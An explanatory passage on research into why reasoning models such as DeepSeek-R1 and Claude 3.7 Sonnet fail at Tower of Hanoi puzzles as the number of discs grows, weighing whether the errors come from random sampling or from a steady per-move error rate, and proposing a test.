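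A language model normally picks each token partly at random, which can cause slips. Shojaee and colleagues switched this randomness off for DeepSeek-R1, and the model then collapsed at eight discs instead of nine, so random choice was not the cause of the collapse. The model could still go wrong at a steady rate for another reason, such as misreading its own list.

A steady error rate also predicts that the first error should come equally early however many discs there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve. Either its error rate rises with the number of discs, or it handles the larger puzzle differently. The defender can reply that more discs are harder to keep track of. This reply adds an assumption, which can be tested by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet the position before every move, as Meyerson and colleagues did for other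 models, and seeing whether its first error still comes earlier with twelve discs than with ten.
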